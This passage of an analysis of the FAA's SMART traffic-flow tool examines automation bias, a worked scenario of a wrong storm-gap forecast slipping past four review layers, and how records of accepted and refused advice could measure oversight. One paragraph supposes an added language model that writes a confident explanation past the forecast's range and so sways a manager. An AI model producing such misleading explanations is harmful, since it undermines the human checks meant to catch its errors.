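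FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 86% of SMART's recommendations on November 4. The Shannon controllers accepted their own solutions less often. The comparison is rough because FAA specialists had already screened SMART's recommendations and the tasks were different. Still, 86% is high enough to raise the question of how closely the managers were checking the recommendations.

The right to refuse SMART's recommendations is useful only if people refuse the bad ones. Refusing good advice usually just wastes a chance to save time. Alaska Airlines' dispatchers were skeptical of Flyways at first, Rose reported, and the airline's planes burned some extra fuel as a result. But if SMART correctly predicts that a sector will have too many aircraft and a manager ignores the prediction, the controller's job becomes harder.

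Westin also warns that software that solves problems the way its users do can gain their trust regardless of how well it performs. ASI's Flyways learns partly from dispatchers' past choices. If SMART learns from traffic managers the same way, they may accept its advice because it looks familiar.

### Do traffic managers have enough time to check?

Most of these experiments involved controllers or pilots dealing with aircraft already in the air. Traffic managers usually have more time to decide. When a flight is an hour or two from a storm, a manager can call another center, check a second weather forecast or wait for an update. That should reduce mistakes caused by haste, so the error rates found in controllers probably don't apply to traffic managers.

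The tendency itself probably carries over, because it comes more from divided attention than from a short deadline. If the 58 recommendations for the Atlanta area had all gone to one manager over four hours, one would have arrived about every four minutes, on top of the manager's other work in a storm. Even with an hour's warning for each flight, the manager would not have had an hour to think about each one.

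Managers also find it harder than controllers to check a tool's output and to learn from experience how far to trust it. A controller can check a warning about two aircraft on radar, but a manager can only compare a forecast for two hours ahead with another forecast, which may use the same data. A controller also learns within minutes whether a decision worked, while a manager may have gone home by the time the flights arrive. If a sector stays quiet after a manager reroutes traffic around it, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have been overloaded.

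The dispatchers and pilots in the flight-planning tests are a closer match because they were choosing routes around forecast weather, so those results should concern the FAA most.

### A wrong storm forecast

Suppose that at 2:00 on a summer afternoon, SMART forecasts a 60-mile gap in a line of storms from 4:00 to 4:30. With the usual 20-mile margin on each side, that leaves a 20-mile corridor. The sector around the gap can take 18 aircraft every 15 minutes, and eight are already due in each of the two 15-minute periods. SMART recommends sending ten more in each, which would bring the sector to its limit.

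The forecast is wrong. The storm on each side grows ten miles into the gap, so at 4:00 the gap is 40 miles wide and has no corridor for the 36 aircraft due to fly through it.

| Who could catch it | What could reveal the mistake | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| SMART specialist, 2:00 | Another forecast shows the gap closing | Each route is shorter, and no sector exceeds its limit |
| Command Center, 2:10 | Twenty new flights depend on one gap | The specialist has already approved the routes |
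| Local manager, 2:20 | Experience of how storms grow in the area | Each center may see only a few of the flights |
| Dispatcher, 2:30 | The airline's own weather forecast | The dispatcher sees only one airline's reroutes |
| Controller and crew, about 3:50 | Radar shows the gap closing | Nothing, but the first aircraft are almost there |

Four people or teams review the routes before takeoff. If each missed 30% of bad recommendations and their mistakes were independent, fewer than 1% would get past all four. But if all four rely on the same forecast, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the share that gets past them all could be close to 30%. Each may also check less carefully because the others are checking too. For example, the Command Center may assume that the specialist looked at the weather, while the specialist assumes that a local manager will object if anything is wrong.

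The Command Center has the best chance of preventing the problem, because its staff can see all the flights together. They could send only half of them through the gap, or make sure that every flight has enough fuel to go around the storms. To do either, they need to know how likely the gap is to close. A forecast that shows only a 60-mile gap leaves this out, and adding a 40% chance of closure would probably change their decision.

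The FAA has another chance to change the plan at about 3:00, if an updated forecast shows the gap narrowing. If the flights take off between 2:45 and 3:15, about half are still on the ground then, and the FAA can hold them or change their routes again. Someone has to notice the update, realize that it affects reroutes approved an hour earlier, and cancel those reroutes. The FAA doesn't seem to have said whose job that is.

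If nobody acts, the controllers have to turn the aircraft away. When 18 aircraft arrive every 15 minutes and each takes ten minutes to cross the sector, about 12 are in it at a time. If turns and holding patterns double the crossing time, there will be 24, well above the FAA's baseline limit of 18. In practice, the controller would stop accepting aircraft long before that, and neighboring sectors would have to hold them.

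Controllers already handle shrinking gaps between aircraft on stormy days, and they would very probably keep these aircraft apart too, but they would have less attention for each one. The mistake they would have to correct also adds to their workload, so they are not the separate layer of protection that officials describe. A bad recommendation usually only causes delays, but one that affects many flights at once can also reduce the margin for error.

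### Could SMART "hallucinate"?

The Democrats who asked for an audit in October worried that SMART's AI might "hallucinate safety-critical information", Ortutay and Funk report. When applied to AI models, "hallucinate" usually means to make up false information and present it as fact. Language models write by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. A likely sentence can be false, so a model may cite a court case that never happened in the same confident style it uses for real ones.

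SMART appears to be a forecasting tool, and the closest equivalent for such a tool is a precise forecast with little basis. If the software has learned from hundreds of storms that gaps of a certain shape usually stay open, it may predict the same for a storm that differs in some important way. The "60 miles" on the screen would look as reliable as it did on days when it was right.

Forecasting errors are easier to find afterward than a language model's errors. By 4:00, anyone with the data can compare the actual width of the gap with the forecast. A language model can be wrong about almost anything, and checking its output may require researching every sentence separately. SMART's output is also limited to things like routes, times and traffic counts. If it recommended a route through a point that doesn't exist, the FAA's flight-plan computers should reject it.

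The objection would apply literally if ASI had added a language model to explain the recommendations. Such a model could write that the gap should stay open until 5:00 even though the forecast ended at 4:30. The explanation wouldn't change the recommended route, but it might lead a busy manager to approve it. If SMART has such a feature, the FAA should test it separately from the forecasts.

"Hallucinate" is therefore probably the wrong word for SMART, but the lawmakers' concern is reasonable. Software can make errors with no sign of uncertainty, and human reviewers are least likely to catch those.

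### Human planning also goes wrong

Duffy replies that people make mistakes too, which is why he wants to give controllers more tools, according to Travel Tomorrow. He is right that SMART should not be held to a standard of perfection. Long before SMART, managers misjudged gaps in storms and closed airspace that aircraft could have used. The tool should be judged by whether managers perform better with it than without it. Metzger and Parasuraman's results suggest that a reliable aid can both improve performance and reduce workload.

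Besides the average number of mistakes, it matters whether they fall on the same day. Suppose that over 100 stormy days with ten gaps each, managers working without SMART misjudge 10% of the gaps, or about one a day, and that SMART misjudges 5%, all on five days of unusual weather. SMART makes half as many mistakes in total, but it gets all ten gaps wrong on each of those five days, and a network that copes easily with one closed gap may not cope with ten.

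This is an extreme case. Managers already share national weather forecasts, so their mistakes also tend to come on the same days. But decisions will vary more across the 22 centers if managers make their own judgments than if they all follow one program. Independent human judgment is most valuable on the rare days when the software is badly wrong, and it is hard for managers to prepare for those days if the software has been right for months.

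O'Donnell, the former FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that SMART must remain "just a tool in the toolbox" and not take over the work. That depends more on whether managers keep making their own forecasts than on SMART's formal authority. If they stop, they will still have the right to reject its suggestions, but they will have less and less basis for doing so.

### What records of accepted and refused advice would show

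You can learn very little from an acceptance rate alone. Two managers who each receive 90 good recommendations and ten bad ones could both accept 86, even if one rejects all ten bad ones and the other accepts them all.

| | Good ones accepted | Good ones refused | Bad ones accepted | Bad ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who checks well | 86 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Manager who accepts 86% at random | about 77 | about 13 | about 9 | about 1 |

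Human checking protects traffic completely in one case and hardly at all in the other. To tell the two cases apart, the FAA has to work out afterward which recommendations were good. It can use weather records to see whether a gap in the weather stayed open, and traffic records to see whether the sectors along the route had room. It can also assess refused recommendations, but it has to estimate what would have happened if the flights had taken those routes.

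The records would be most useful if they showed when managers made each decision and how long they took. If managers refuse most bad recommendations on quiet mornings but accept them on stormy afternoons, they are probably too busy to check. If they typically approve a route within ten seconds, they can't be comparing it with another forecast.

The FAA should soon have enough data to measure how often managers catch bad recommendations. If the Washington rate held across the country, SMART would make roughly 170 recommendations a day, and if 5% of those were bad, there would be about 255 bad ones in a month. The FAA could also add deliberately bad recommendations to training simulations and count how many of them managers catch, much as airport security tests its screeners with false images of weapons.

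A log of recommendations can't reveal omission errors, because it contains only the cases in which SMART gave advice. To find these errors, the FAA would have to start with the sectors that became overloaded and check whether SMART or a manager had predicted the overload.

Judging whether human decisions are a sufficient safeguard also requires knowing what managers think they are supposed to do. In a letter that Representative Ocasio-Cortez published, lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give SMART's recommendations compared with other factors. If managers have to justify every refusal but can accept with one click, they will accept more often than if both require a reason, even if the recommendations are no better.
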